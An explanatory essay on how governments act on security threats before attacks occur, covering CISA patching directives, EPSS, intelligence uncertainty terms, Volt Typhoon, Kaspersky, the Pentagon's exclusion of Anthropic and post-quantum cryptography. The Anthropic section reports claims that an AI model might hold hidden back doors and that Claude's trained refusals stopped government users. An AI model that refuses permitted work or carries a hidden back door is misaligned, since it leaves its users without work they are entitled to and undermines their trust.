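Organisations often have reasons to delay a software update, because it needs testing in case it breaks other programs, and installing it can interrupt a service. CISA can overrule such delays at civilian federal agencies by issuing a binding operational directive (BOD). In 2019 it gave them 15 days to fix critical flaws in systems connected to the internet and 30 days for the next most severe group. It based these deadlines on standard severity scores, which reflect how easy an attack would be and how much damage it could do, but not whether anyone is carrying it out.

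In November 2021 CISA added a rule based on observed attacks. CISA's *BOD 22-01* set up the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue and ordered agencies to fix every flaw in it. A flaw has to meet three criteria:

- it has a number in the CVE system, the standard public list of flaws;
- there is reliable evidence of exploitation in the wild;
- there is a clear remedy, such as an update from the maker.

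Agencies normally had two weeks to fix a newly catalogued flaw, or six months if its identification number was assigned before 2021. They had to disconnect any system they could not fix in time. By spring 2022 CISA was typically allowing three weeks, according to The Record.

CISA chose observed exploitation as its test because severity scores were a poor guide to what attackers do. Attackers had never used most of the flaws rated critical, and some of the worst attacks combined several flaws with lower ratings. If attackers use fewer than 4% of flaws, an agency that treated every flaw as urgent would be responding to a false alarm more than 96% of the time. That could still make sense under the break-even rule if fixing a flaw cost less than 4% of the expected damage from an attack. But agencies have limited staff to test and install updates, so fixing one flaw delays fixing another, and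 they need a way to rank flaws even when every repair would be worth its cost.

CISA sets a high standard for evidence of exploitation. When a researcher or company reports an attack, CISA staff meet with them to discuss the evidence. Staff trust a maker's announcement, but they check the original source of a news story and leave the flaw off CISA's list if they have doubts. A published, working attack method is neither necessary nor sufficient for listing a flaw, so a demonstration as convincing as the Jeep hack would not qualify by itself.

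The catalogue seems to have helped. The number of catalogued flaws that federal agencies left exposed for 45 days or more fell by 72%, according to CISA figures reported by SecurityWeek. CISA removes a flaw from the catalogue if the update that fixes it causes a worse problem, and restores it once the maker has corrected the update.

But the rule doesn't require anyone to act until someone else has been attacked and has noticed. CISA reported that attackers had used 42% of exploited flaws by the day of disclosure, 50% within two days and 75% within 28 days. In the fastest cases, the catalogue could protect only later victims. The catalogue also depends on investigators finding evidence of an attack, and a careful spy who uses a flaw against three embassies may leave none.

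Security companies describe an even larger gap, although they sell products intended to close it. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* reports that attackers had a working attack for half of 52 prominent flaws before the flaws were publicly disclosed. Garrity writes in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines outlined in CISA BOD* that VulnCheck, which sells information about exploited flaws, often has evidence that a flaw is being exploited days, months or years before CISA lists it.

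### Predicting the next attack

Organisations that want to act before an attack can use the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that attackers will try to use a particular flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, publishes new scores every day. A statistical model trained on past attacks calculates the scores from factors such as the type of flaw, who makes the product and whether anyone has published attack code.

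FIRST compared this approach with severity scores on about 139,000 flaws, 3,852 of which attackers tried to exploit in October 2023. An organisation that fixed every flaw with a severity of at least 7 out of 10 would have fixed 57% of the total, including 82% of the attacked flaws, but only one repair in 25 would have been for an attacked flaw. If it had instead fixed every flaw with an EPSS score of at least 10%, it would have fixed 2.7% of the total, and about two-thirds of those repairs would have been for attacked flaws.

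But the EPSS rule also missed more threats, because it covered only 63% of the exploited flaws. Drug regulators face the same trade-off when they raise the threshold for a safety signal. An organisation could miss fewer attacks by lowering the EPSS threshold, and should do so where a break-in would be especially harmful.

EPSS comes closer than the other rules to supplying the probability in the break-even formula, and FIRST can check its predictions against what happens each month. This is possible because software in general has a long record of attacks, even if a particular flaw has none. But the model learns mainly from attacks that monitoring systems detect, so it is better at predicting widespread attacks than rare, targeted ones. And because it learns from past attacks, if AI lets attackers exploit flaws that used to be too difficult, the scores will be too low until the training data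 includes enough of the new attacks.

### Three days without a known attack

On 10 June 2026 CISA moved away from relying so heavily on observed exploitation. Its new directive replaced those of 2019 and 2021, though the catalogue remains. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) sets a repair deadline for each flaw from the answers to four yes-or-no questions:

- **Public exposure:** can untrusted people reach the affected system over a public network such as the internet?
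- **Known exploitation:** is the flaw in the catalogue?
- **Full automation:** can attackers reliably automate the whole attack, from finding targets to breaking in?
- **Total control:** would the attack give them complete control of the software, or all the information on the system?

The answers can combine in 16 ways, which CERT/CC lists in *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*. In the table below, "upgrade" means the agency can wait until the system's next scheduled major upgrade, and "check" means it must also investigate whether attackers have already broken in.

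| | Neither automation nor total control | Total control only | Automation only | Automation and total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not exposed, not known to be exploited | Upgrade | Upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |
| Exposed, not known to be exploited | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Not exposed, exploited | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and check |
| Exposed, exploited | 14 days | 3 days and check | 3 days | 3 days and check |

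Any flaw that meets at least three of the four conditions has a three-day deadline, but known exploitation carries more weight than any other single condition. A flaw that meets only that condition has a 14-day deadline, while a flaw that meets only one of the others can wait at least 60 days.

Suppose researchers find a flaw in a mail server that anyone can reach over the internet. An automated program could find such servers and take complete control of them, but nobody is known to have done so. The flaw meets every condition except known exploitation, and the agency has three days to fix it. Under the 2021 rule, the flaw would not have qualified for the catalogue. The 2019 directive would have allowed 15 days if the flaw had a critical severity score.

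If attackers then use the flaw and CISA adds it to the catalogue, the deadline is still three days, but the agency must now check for a break-in, because installing a fix does not remove an attacker who is already inside. CISA's guidance, summarised by Inside Privacy, recommends that staff save evidence from the computer's memory and then install the fix within 24 hours of the catalogue entry. They should analyse the evidence over the next day and finish a report within 72 hours.

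Known exploitation makes a larger difference if the agency takes the server off the public internet. The deadline for the unexploited flaw then becomes 60 days, so an agency that cannot safely install the fix in three days can disconnect the server and install it later. If attackers are using the flaw, disconnecting the server does not extend the deadline, because they may already be inside the agency's network and could reach the server from there.

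CISA can therefore demand its fastest repair based on what a flaw would let attackers do, before it has evidence of an attack. The FDA similarly considers exploitability for medical devices, but it relies on the manufacturer's judgement, while CISA sets fixed deadlines. In the table's seven other pairs of cases, a known attack still shortens the deadline.

CISA gave AI as one reason for the change, warning in the directive that attackers using it may leave defenders less time between the release of a fix and the first attack. The directive also reflects priorities in an executive order on AI that President Trump had signed the week before. In a blog post quoted by CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*, CISA's Chris Butera and Jonathan Spring wrote that AI was helping both researchers and adversaries find flaws, and that defenders were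 already struggling to keep up. They cited a report by the telecoms company Verizon, which found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of catalogued flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time for a full repair had risen to 43 days.

Those figures could also be an argument against shorter deadlines, since organisations were already failing to meet the longer ones. CISA addressed this by letting agencies postpone most other repairs. At one large agency it studied, only 1% of flaws had a three-day deadline and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. If other agencies are similar, they could make room for urgent repairs without hiring many more people.

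Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's catalogue, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. This is compatible with only 1% of flaws getting that deadline, because an agency with 10,000 unfixed flaws would still have 100 to fix within three days. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls the deadlines "bordering on unrealistic". It also notes that CISA's guidance does not cover flaws that have no patch, or flaws that attackers are using but CISA has not yet catalogued.

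Agencies may also struggle to answer the questions. CISA says it publishes answers for every numbered flaw, except to the question about public exposure, which depends on the agency's own systems. But Garrity found that CISA had assessed automation and control for only 45.8% of flaws. VulnCheck sells the missing assessments, so it has an interest in stressing the gap. Still, an agency that has to make these assessments itself could use up much of a three-day deadline before starting the repair.

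Agencies do not have to meet the new deadlines until 7 December 2026, so there are no results yet. Cloud companies that serve the federal government must adopt matching rules by the same date, according to FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves them. One agency's figures are not enough to show whether three days is feasible. A better test will be how many agencies meet the deadline and how often they have to undo a repair because they had too little time to test it.

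### Europe's duty to report attacks

The European Union also uses exploitation in the wild as a threshold, but for when a flaw must be reported to the authorities. Its Cyber Resilience Act, which came into force in December 2024, covers most products that contain software or connect to a network. The act set the reporting duty to start on 11 September 2026, including for products already on sale. HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map* notes that most of the other requirements, including a policy for handling reports of flaws, apply from December 2027.

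When a manufacturer learns that attackers are using a flaw in its product, it must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. The reports go to a national cybersecurity team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A manufacturer that fails to report can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but small companies cannot be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline.

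CISA's directive applies to organisations that use software, whereas the European duty applies to the companies that make it. The authorities can therefore learn about an attack before a fix exists, when CISA's catalogue might have no remedy to list. But the European duty arises only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious attacker has used the flaw. If a researcher has merely demonstrated the flaw, the manufacturer may report it but does not have to, however dangerous it is.

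The EU requires a company to report a flaw only once it is under attack, whereas CISA can order a three-day repair without an attack. Reporting is a small burden compared with an emergency repair, but reporting an unfixed flaw is risky because the information could leak or a government could use it for spying. Dozens of security experts raised this objection in an open letter in 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the act. The legislators kept the 24-hour deadline but allowed national teams to delay passing on details in exceptional cases. Limiting the duty to flaws under attack also reduces the risk, since at least one attacker already knows about them.

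## Acting on intelligence about adversaries and suppliers

Threat intelligence is harder to check than a software flaw. Engineers anywhere can examine a flaw and largely agree on what an attacker could do with it. Intelligence concerns what a government, a hacking group or a supplier intends to do or could do, and it often comes from informers or intercepted messages that an agency would lose access to if it revealed them. People outside the agency often cannot check this evidence themselves, so officials who act on it depend heavily on how analysts describe it.

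### How analysts express uncertainty

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the invasion of March 2003, investigators found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. Much of the evidence that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories came from an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who later admitted that he had made it up. United Nations inspectors had searched hundreds of sites in the four months before the invasion without finding such stockpiles, so they were already gathering better evidence when the war began.

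According to a research note from the National Intelligence University, the 2002 estimate was one of several that used confidence terms without explaining them. That failure and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led Congress to require, in 2004, that reviewers check how well analysts express uncertainty. The agencies turned this requirement into a common standard in 2007. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, issued the 2015 version, *ICD 203*. It gives analysts seven degrees of likelihood, each with two permitted wordings.

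| Probability | Wording | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |

When a word has no fixed probability range, readers supply their own. *Def of Estimative Expressions*, an early survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers, found reasonable agreement on what "likely" and "probable" meant but none on "possible".

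Analysts state their confidence separately from the likelihood of an event because confidence describes how good the evidence and reasoning behind the judgment are. Two reports may give an attack the same probability, one based on several independent sources and the other on a single defector, but one new fact could easily overturn the second. The directive tells analysts not to put both measures in one sentence, because readers may take "high confidence" to mean "very likely". Saylor Academy's *Looking at the Fine Print* cites an American estimate on Iran in which analysts judged "with high confidence" that the country would be unable to make enough plutonium for a weapon before about 2015. They gave no likelihood, so a reader could not tell whether they meant 75% or 99%.

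An official needs the likelihood to judge whether a threat passes the threshold for a given action. They also need the confidence level, because low confidence is a reason to look for more information first if time allows. The likelihood terms can still mislead, because even a "remote" threat may justify action. The term means a probability of at least 1%, which is higher than the 0.4% that justified the $2 million measure in the earlier example. The scale has no term for probabilities below 1%.

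Careful wording does not make a judgment correct, and it can be taken too far. Treverton, a former chair of the National Intelligence Council, which produces the national estimates, complains that the reforms after Iraq made analysts even more risk-averse and their prose absurdly hedged.

### The threshold for an emergency directive

The intelligence standard sets no minimum probability for acting on a threat. A 2015 U.S. law sets a threshold in words for civilian federal agencies' computers. It allows the Secretary of Homeland Security to issue an emergency directive in response to a "known or reasonably suspected" threat, flaw or incident that poses a substantial threat to an agency's information security. The secretary, who acts through CISA, can order the agency to take any lawful action to protect its systems, including those that contractors run for it. The directive must give reasons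 and a duration, and must use the least intrusive means possible. If an attack is imminent and a directive would probably be too slow, the secretary can use the government's own intrusion-prevention tools on the agency's systems. Military and intelligence systems are exempt from these directives.

CISA can order agencies to fix a software flaw even when it knows of no attack that has used the flaw. It did so in January 2020, when it gave agencies ten business days to fix a Windows flaw that the NSA had reported to Microsoft. Deadlines can be much shorter. MeriTalk (2026) reports that CISA issued a directive about certain Cisco network systems on a Wednesday in February 2026. Agencies had to list the systems they used by the end of Thursday and install Cisco's updates for two flaws by 5 p.m. on Friday.

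Reasonable suspicion is a low threshold, but the resulting orders are temporary and apply mostly to the government itself. CISA has closed ten directives issued between 2019 and 2024 after finding that they had served their purpose, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Closes Ten Emergency Directives After Federal Cyber Reviews*. Deciding whether to act on the same level of suspicion is harder when the suspected threat is a foreign army's hackers inside a private water company, or a supplier that depends on government customers.

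### Volt Typhoon: access without an attack

In May 2023 Microsoft and the security agencies of the United States and four allies reported that Chinese state hackers had broken into American infrastructure organisations, some of them on Guam, a Pacific island with important US military bases. Microsoft calls the group Volt Typhoon. The hackers mostly used administrative tools already on their victims' computers, so scanners had little malicious software to find.

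The American agencies issued a more serious warning in February 2024. They had confirmed intrusions at communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and in some cases the hackers had kept their access for at least five years. The hackers had copied password databases and, at some organisations, could reach systems that control physical equipment, but they had not disrupted anything.

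The agencies had observed the intrusions but had to infer their purpose. They judged with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt equipment, and said it would do so in a major crisis or war with the United States. Their main reason was that the targets and behaviour did not fit ordinary spying, since a small water utility has few secrets that would justify hiding in its network for years. This was a good argument about what the access was for, but it did not show how likely an attack was, which would depend on whether a crisis came and what China's leaders then decided.

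The government ordered very little. In December 2023 the FBI, with a court's permission, deleted the group's software from hundreds of outdated American routers that the hackers had been using to hide their traffic. Otherwise the agencies recommended precautions, such as installing updates, strengthening logins and keeping better records of network activity. Emergency directives do not bind private utilities, and the EPA had already withdrawn a March 2023 requirement that states check the cybersecurity of water systems. It did so that October, after several states and water associations challenged the requirement in court. The precautions also keep out criminals, so a utility could justify most of them even if the agencies had misjudged China's purpose.

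Later evidence has mostly supported the warning. In 2025 the industrial security company Dragos reported that the group had spent more than 300 days in the network of a small electricity and water utility in Massachusetts and had taken information about its operating procedures and the layout of its grid. The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials at a meeting in Geneva in December 2024 had made ambiguous remarks linking the intrusions to American support for Taiwan, which the Americans present took as an indirect admission. China publicly denies responsibility. An NSA official said in July 2025 that the campaign had failed to keep its hidden access, though nobody can be sure that investigators have found every intrusion. None of these accounts describes a disruptive attack, which is consistent with the warning because the agencies had expected one only in a crisis.

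### Kaspersky: a supplier under foreign law

Investigators found the Volt Typhoon hackers inside American networks, but customers had installed Kaspersky's antivirus software themselves. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security told civilian agencies to find the Russian company's products on their systems within 30 days, plan their removal within 60 and begin it within 90. The department used a binding operational directive, which the U.S. Code also allows for a threat, vulnerability or risk that is only "known or reasonably suspected".

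The department argued that antivirus software would be an excellent tool for spying because it can read almost every file on a computer and receives frequent updates from its maker. It also argued that Russian law allowed the intelligence services to demand Kaspersky's help and to intercept data passing through Russian networks, and that some of the company's officials had ties to those services. The department did not have to show that Kaspersky had ever helped Russian intelligence. It let the company respond in writing before removal began, and then confirmed the order.

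In December 2017 Congress passed its own ban on federal use of Kaspersky's products. Kaspersky sued over both the directive and the statute, and lost in 2018. The company argued that Congress had punished it without a trial. The D.C. Circuit held that the ban was a precaution and not a punishment, and that it was reasonable given the chance that Kaspersky's products could compromise federal systems and the harm this could do. The judges did not decide whether the directive was justified, because overturning it would not have helped the company while the statute remained in force.

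The public evidence of misuse is mainly one episode. In October 2017 American newspapers, citing unnamed officials, reported that Israeli spies inside Kaspersky's network had seen Russian hackers using the company's software to search for American secrets. The Russians had reportedly obtained classified files from the home computer of an NSA employee. Kaspersky confirmed that its software had detected NSA hacking tools on a home computer in 2014 and uploaded an archive containing classified documents, but said that its chief executive had ordered staff to delete the files and that nobody had passed them on. The episode showed that the software could collect American secrets, but only anonymous reports connected this collection to the Russian state, and the US government never published evidence that would settle the matter.

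In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software to anyone in the United States, starting in July, and from updating existing copies, starting at the end of September. Its reasons were again Russia's power over the company and the software's access to customers' computers. Kaspersky called the concerns theoretical and offered to let outsiders verify its products, but the department did not think this would remove the risk. Shortly before the September deadline, Kaspersky's software removed itself from many American customers' computers and installed another company's antivirus program, which surprised some of them. Kaspersky had arranged the switch to keep its customers protected, but the switch also showed how much control a maker of antivirus software has over its customers' computers.

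The 2017 order is easier to defend than the 2024 ban. Agencies had many other antivirus products to choose from, so even a small probability of Russian interference could justify switching. The 2024 ban closed the company's American business and stopped private customers from choosing for themselves, though most of them have nothing that Russian intelligence wants. But Russia had invaded Ukraine by then, which made it more plausible that the Russian government would use any access it had.

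### Anthropic: a supplier with its own conditions

In March 2026 the Pentagon applied a law on supply-chain risks to an American company, Anthropic. The military had been using Anthropic's Claude models under terms that prohibited their use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded the right to use them for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused. On 3 March Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, declared the company's products a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon then had 180 days to remove them, and contractors could not use them in work for the Pentagon.

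The government gave its reasons in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic. Michael argued that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden biases or back doors. He also objected to Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon, and to an incident in which one of its executives had questioned Claude's use in an operation abroad. Anthropic described that incident as a misunderstanding.

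Hegseth had invoked two statutes, so the dispute went to two courts. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The statute before her covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. By then, nobody disputed that Anthropic could not reach, alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it, or that the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new version. The government now argued that Anthropic might put something harmful into a future version, and Lin replied that many suppliers could do that in an update. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, but said the difference was trust. Lin found no reason to expect sabotage, and noted that the day after the designation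 Michael had told Anthropic the two sides were "very close" to a deal. She concluded that the government had punished the company for its speech.

The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Its two-to-one decision on 25 September upheld the exclusion under a broader 2018 law, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic admits training Claude to refuse some tasks, and that its restrictions had already stopped government users more than once. The questions about the operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

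According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Judge Katsas accepted that Anthropic's intentions were good but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The lack of a remote switch did not settle the matter, because the Pentagon would need new versions of Claude, each shaped by Anthropic's training. The law also requires a finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The majority let Hegseth make "a clean break" instead of examining every possible use of Claude.

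Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deception. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract. She warned that, under the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, also predicts uncertainty for other contractors.

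The two courts were partly answering different questions. Lin looked for signs that Anthropic would secretly sabotage its product, and found none. Katsas asked whether the product might refuse to do something the Pentagon wanted, and there was some record of that. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute. But the courts disagreed about motive. The appeals court found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI regulation.

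The evidence of refusals was limited. The episode Lin describes happened at the CDC, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the military's version, the two disputed restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Still, a military commander has good reason to worry about software that might decline an order, and a critical analysis in Lawfare granted that Claude raised some real questions of reliability. The Pentagon could have addressed them by switching suppliers, which both sides agreed it was free to do and Anthropic had offered to help with. The supply-chain label went further by also barring contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

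As in the Pfizer case, the company has borne the cost of waiting for a judgment in Washington. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in April the appeals court refused to suspend the exclusion. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military purchases during a war. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. The request was still pending in late November, and the exclusion remained in force.

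### What a capability proves

Critics of such decisions usually object that nobody outside government can check secret evidence, and that almost any supplier could do harm if it chose. The second objection matters because evidence makes a threat more probable only if it is more likely to turn up when the threat is real. Suppose officials think there is a 1% chance that a supplier will sabotage its product. Learning that it could send out a harmful update leaves the estimate at 1%, because an honest supplier could do the same. If they learn something that is four times as common among saboteurs as among honest suppliers, the estimate rises to about 4%.

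Volt Typhoon's behaviour was strong evidence by this standard, because ordinary spies had little reason to spend years inside water utilities. Russia's legal power over Kaspersky was weaker evidence but still relevant, since most of the company's competitors were not subject to it. The claim that Anthropic might poison its models had little such evidence behind it. A company planning secret sabotage would have had more reason to accept the Pentagon's terms quietly than to quarrel in public, although the quarrel may suggest a motive.

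A supplier's capabilities affect how much harm it could do. They can justify precautions with every supplier of critical software, such as testing each version and keeping an alternative ready, but they are a poor reason to ban only one supplier.

Security officials reply that if they wait for an attack, they will act too late to prevent it. They are right about an attack that an enemy prepares in secret and saves for a war, because there may be no smaller incidents to learn from first. But they can act before any damage occurs without relying on evidence of capability alone. In the Volt Typhoon case, they acted on evidence of preparation and published enough technical detail for utilities to search their own networks. Microsoft and Dragos found the same group independently. Outsiders could therefore check the intrusions, though not everything the agencies knew about China's plans.

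When officials can't publish their evidence, others with access to secrets can examine it. Judges can read classified material in private, and legislators can question the agency behind closed doors. The Pentagon weakened this kind of check in the Anthropic case. Its regulations called for a risk assessment from its intelligence chief, but Michael wrote the assessment while negotiating the contract. The narrower statute also required Hegseth to tell Congress which milder measures the Pentagon had considered and why they would not work. Lin found that his letters did not mention any. Hegseth could have met both requirements without revealing a secret to the public.

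## Cryptography: replacing codes before anyone is known to have broken them

Cryptographers can usually judge a threat for themselves, because they publish their attacks and check each other's mathematics, whereas outsiders had to trust intelligence analysts about what Volt Typhoon was preparing to do. Cryptographers often call a code broken as soon as someone finds an attack faster than trying every possible key, even if no existing computer could carry it out.

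They take such theoretical attacks seriously because attacks tend to improve and replacing a code takes years. Every program and device that exchanges messages has to support the new code before anyone can switch off the old one. A spy can also copy encrypted data today and read it once an attack becomes practical. No later repair will protect that copy, a problem that the Jeep and the pacemakers did not have.

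### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a Canadian mathematician, turned this reasoning into a simple test. Suppose that data must stay secret for x years, that replacing the code will take y years, and that attackers will be able to break the old code in z years. Trouble has already begun if

**x + y > z**

Suppose a hospital must keep its records secret for 10 years, needs 7 years to replace its encryption, and will face a working attack in 12. It is already late in starting the replacement. Records it sends in year 7, just before it finishes the replacement, must stay secret until year 17, but attackers will be able to read them from year 12. The same problem affects everything it sends between year 2 and year 7.

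The hospital would have to finish within two years to avoid any exposure. Finishing in four would expose two years of records instead of five, so hurrying helps even when it is too late to be completely safe.

Nobody knows z in advance, so an organisation has to estimate the probability that a break will come within x + y years. It can then use that probability in the break-even rule. The test is too strict for most digital signatures, which prove who wrote a message or a program. An attacker cannot forge a signature before breaking the code, and there is usually no secret to protect until then, so x is zero. With the same figures, the hospital would replace its signatures five years before the attack.

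### Two weakened hash functions

MD5 and SHA-1 are hash functions, which turn a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Signing software normally signs the fingerprint instead of the whole file. If an attacker can make a harmless file and a harmful file with the same fingerprint (a collision), a signature on the harmless file is also valid for the harmful one.

| | MD5 | SHA-1 |
|---|---|---|
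| Calculations to find a collision by trial and error | about 2⁶⁴ | about 2⁸⁰ |
| First published attack on the full function | August 2004, about an hour on a large IBM server | February 2005, an estimated 2⁶⁹ calculations |
| First published collision | August 2004 | February 2017, about 2⁶³ calculations |
| Known malicious use | Flame, discovered in 2012 | None |

The Chinese cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang led both of the first attacks. Her team's attack on SHA-1 needed about 2,000 times fewer calculations than trial and error, but still too many for anyone to try it publicly. In March 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) nevertheless told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for signatures by the end of 2010. It later extended the deadline to the end of 2013.

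Browser makers followed more slowly. Google's Chrome stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates from public websites in January 2017. The next month, researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI published two different documents with the same SHA-1 fingerprint. The computation would have taken 6,500 years on one ordinary processor, plus 110 years on one graphics chip.

The first attack on MD5 was already practical when Wang's team announced it. Microsoft told its programmers in 2005 to stop using MD5 in new code, but MD5 had never been a US government standard, so NIST had no phase-out date to set. In 2008 an international team used about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles to forge a certificate that would have let them impersonate any secure website. The companies that issue website certificates then quickly dropped MD5.

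One of Microsoft's licensing services still used MD5. The makers of Flame, a program that spied on computers in the Middle East, exploited this to forge a Microsoft signature and pass Flame off as a Windows update. Marc Stevens, a Dutch cryptographer, later found that they had used a collision method unlike any in the published research. Someone had been working on MD5 in secret, so the published attacks did not cover everything attackers could do.

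Officials had 12 years between the first attack on SHA-1 and the first collision. That was enough time, even though they missed their own deadline by three years, but they could not have known in 2006 that they would have so long. Flame succeeded because Microsoft had overlooked an old use of MD5, which is why guidance on replacing codes usually begins with an inventory of where an organisation uses them.

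### Preparing for quantum computers

Much of the internet's security depends on two kinds of code. RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a related problem. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve both problems quickly, but nobody has yet built one.

In August 2015 the NSA announced that it would move to post-quantum cryptography, codes that can resist quantum computers. It advised organisations still using RSA not to spend heavily on switching to elliptic curves, since they would soon have to change again.

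NIST invited proposals for new codes in 2016 and encouraged researchers to attack them. In 2022 one researcher broke Rainbow, a finalist, with a weekend of computing on a laptop, and two others broke another candidate, SIKE, in about an hour on a single processor core. An organisation that had rushed to adopt either would have replaced a code threatened by a future machine with one that an ordinary computer could break. This risk is the main argument for waiting, and it became weaker in August 2024, when NIST published its first three standards. Two of them, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

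In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14412, which sets deadlines for the government to adopt post-quantum codes. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the most important systems must use these codes for key exchange by 2030 and for signatures by 2031, and agencies must finish the whole migration by 2035. Putting key exchange first fits Mosca's reasoning, because spies can copy data now but cannot yet forge signatures. In 2024 the government estimated that the civilian agencies' migration would cost about $7.1 billion.

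### Anthropic's lattice papers

By the time of the order, AI models were also becoming good at finding weaknesses in codes. In July 2026 researchers at Anthropic used one of the company's models to weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and to improve attacks on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used code for encrypting data with a shared key. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that neither result affected any system in use.

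Outsiders could easily check the HAWK attack because it recovered keys from a weaker version of the scheme within hours. The AES result was a subtler speed-up. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that even if a computer has checked the proof of such a result, an expert must confirm that it proves the right statement. A cryptographer quoted by Willison (2026) welcomed the timing because AI could test the new codes while the world was still choosing among them.

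Anthropic's next results concerned codes already in use. On 16 November it sent findings about lattices to several cryptographers, some of whom later helped form the 21-member Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). Over the next two weeks, rumours spread that AI had broken important codes, including a false claim about RSA.

Anthropic published four papers with computer-checked proofs on 30 November. Three support the security of lattice-based codes, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026). The fourth describes a way for a quantum computer to attack the kind of lattice that ML-KEM and ML-DSA use.

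CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that, even against the smallest versions of the standards, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, which makes it much slower than attacks that were already impractical. The attack matters in theory because the codes' resistance to quantum attack would grow much more slowly than cryptographers had believed if designers enlarged them in a certain way. The outside reviewers expected others to improve the attack, but could not say whether the improvements would ever threaten the standards.

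The group advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, since a quantum computer could break the old codes with far fewer resources. It also recommended using the highest security level each application can support, combining codes based on different mathematics, and designing systems so that one code can be replaced quickly. Anthropic wrote that the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices" but have no practical consequences for today's systems. ABC News' *'Do not ignore this'* (2026) quotes both statements.

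This was close to an ideal warning. Experts outside the company saw the evidence two weeks early, estimated how far the attack was from being practical, and recommended proportionate precautions. Anyone else could then read the papers.

### The warnings of 2 to 5 December

Two days later, American officials issued a warning without publishing the evidence for it. In a joint statement, the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office said that American AI companies had "disclosed discoveries that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". After consulting the companies, the agencies judged that these advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat", but they called on industry and government to upgrade their systems quickly.

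The NSA also issued its own, more urgent notice. It urged operators of the most sensitive government and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum codes. It described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" and warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read later (quoted in Shao, 2026, *Days after Anthropic’s cryptography breakthrough*).

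The NSA's guidance told operators to find and remove several codes not approved for the networks it covered, including some that are common in websites, software signing and cryptocurrencies. The NSA did not claim that anyone had broken these codes. Matishak and Martin write that it suggested larger versions of older codes, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a stopgap where operators could not yet install the new standards.

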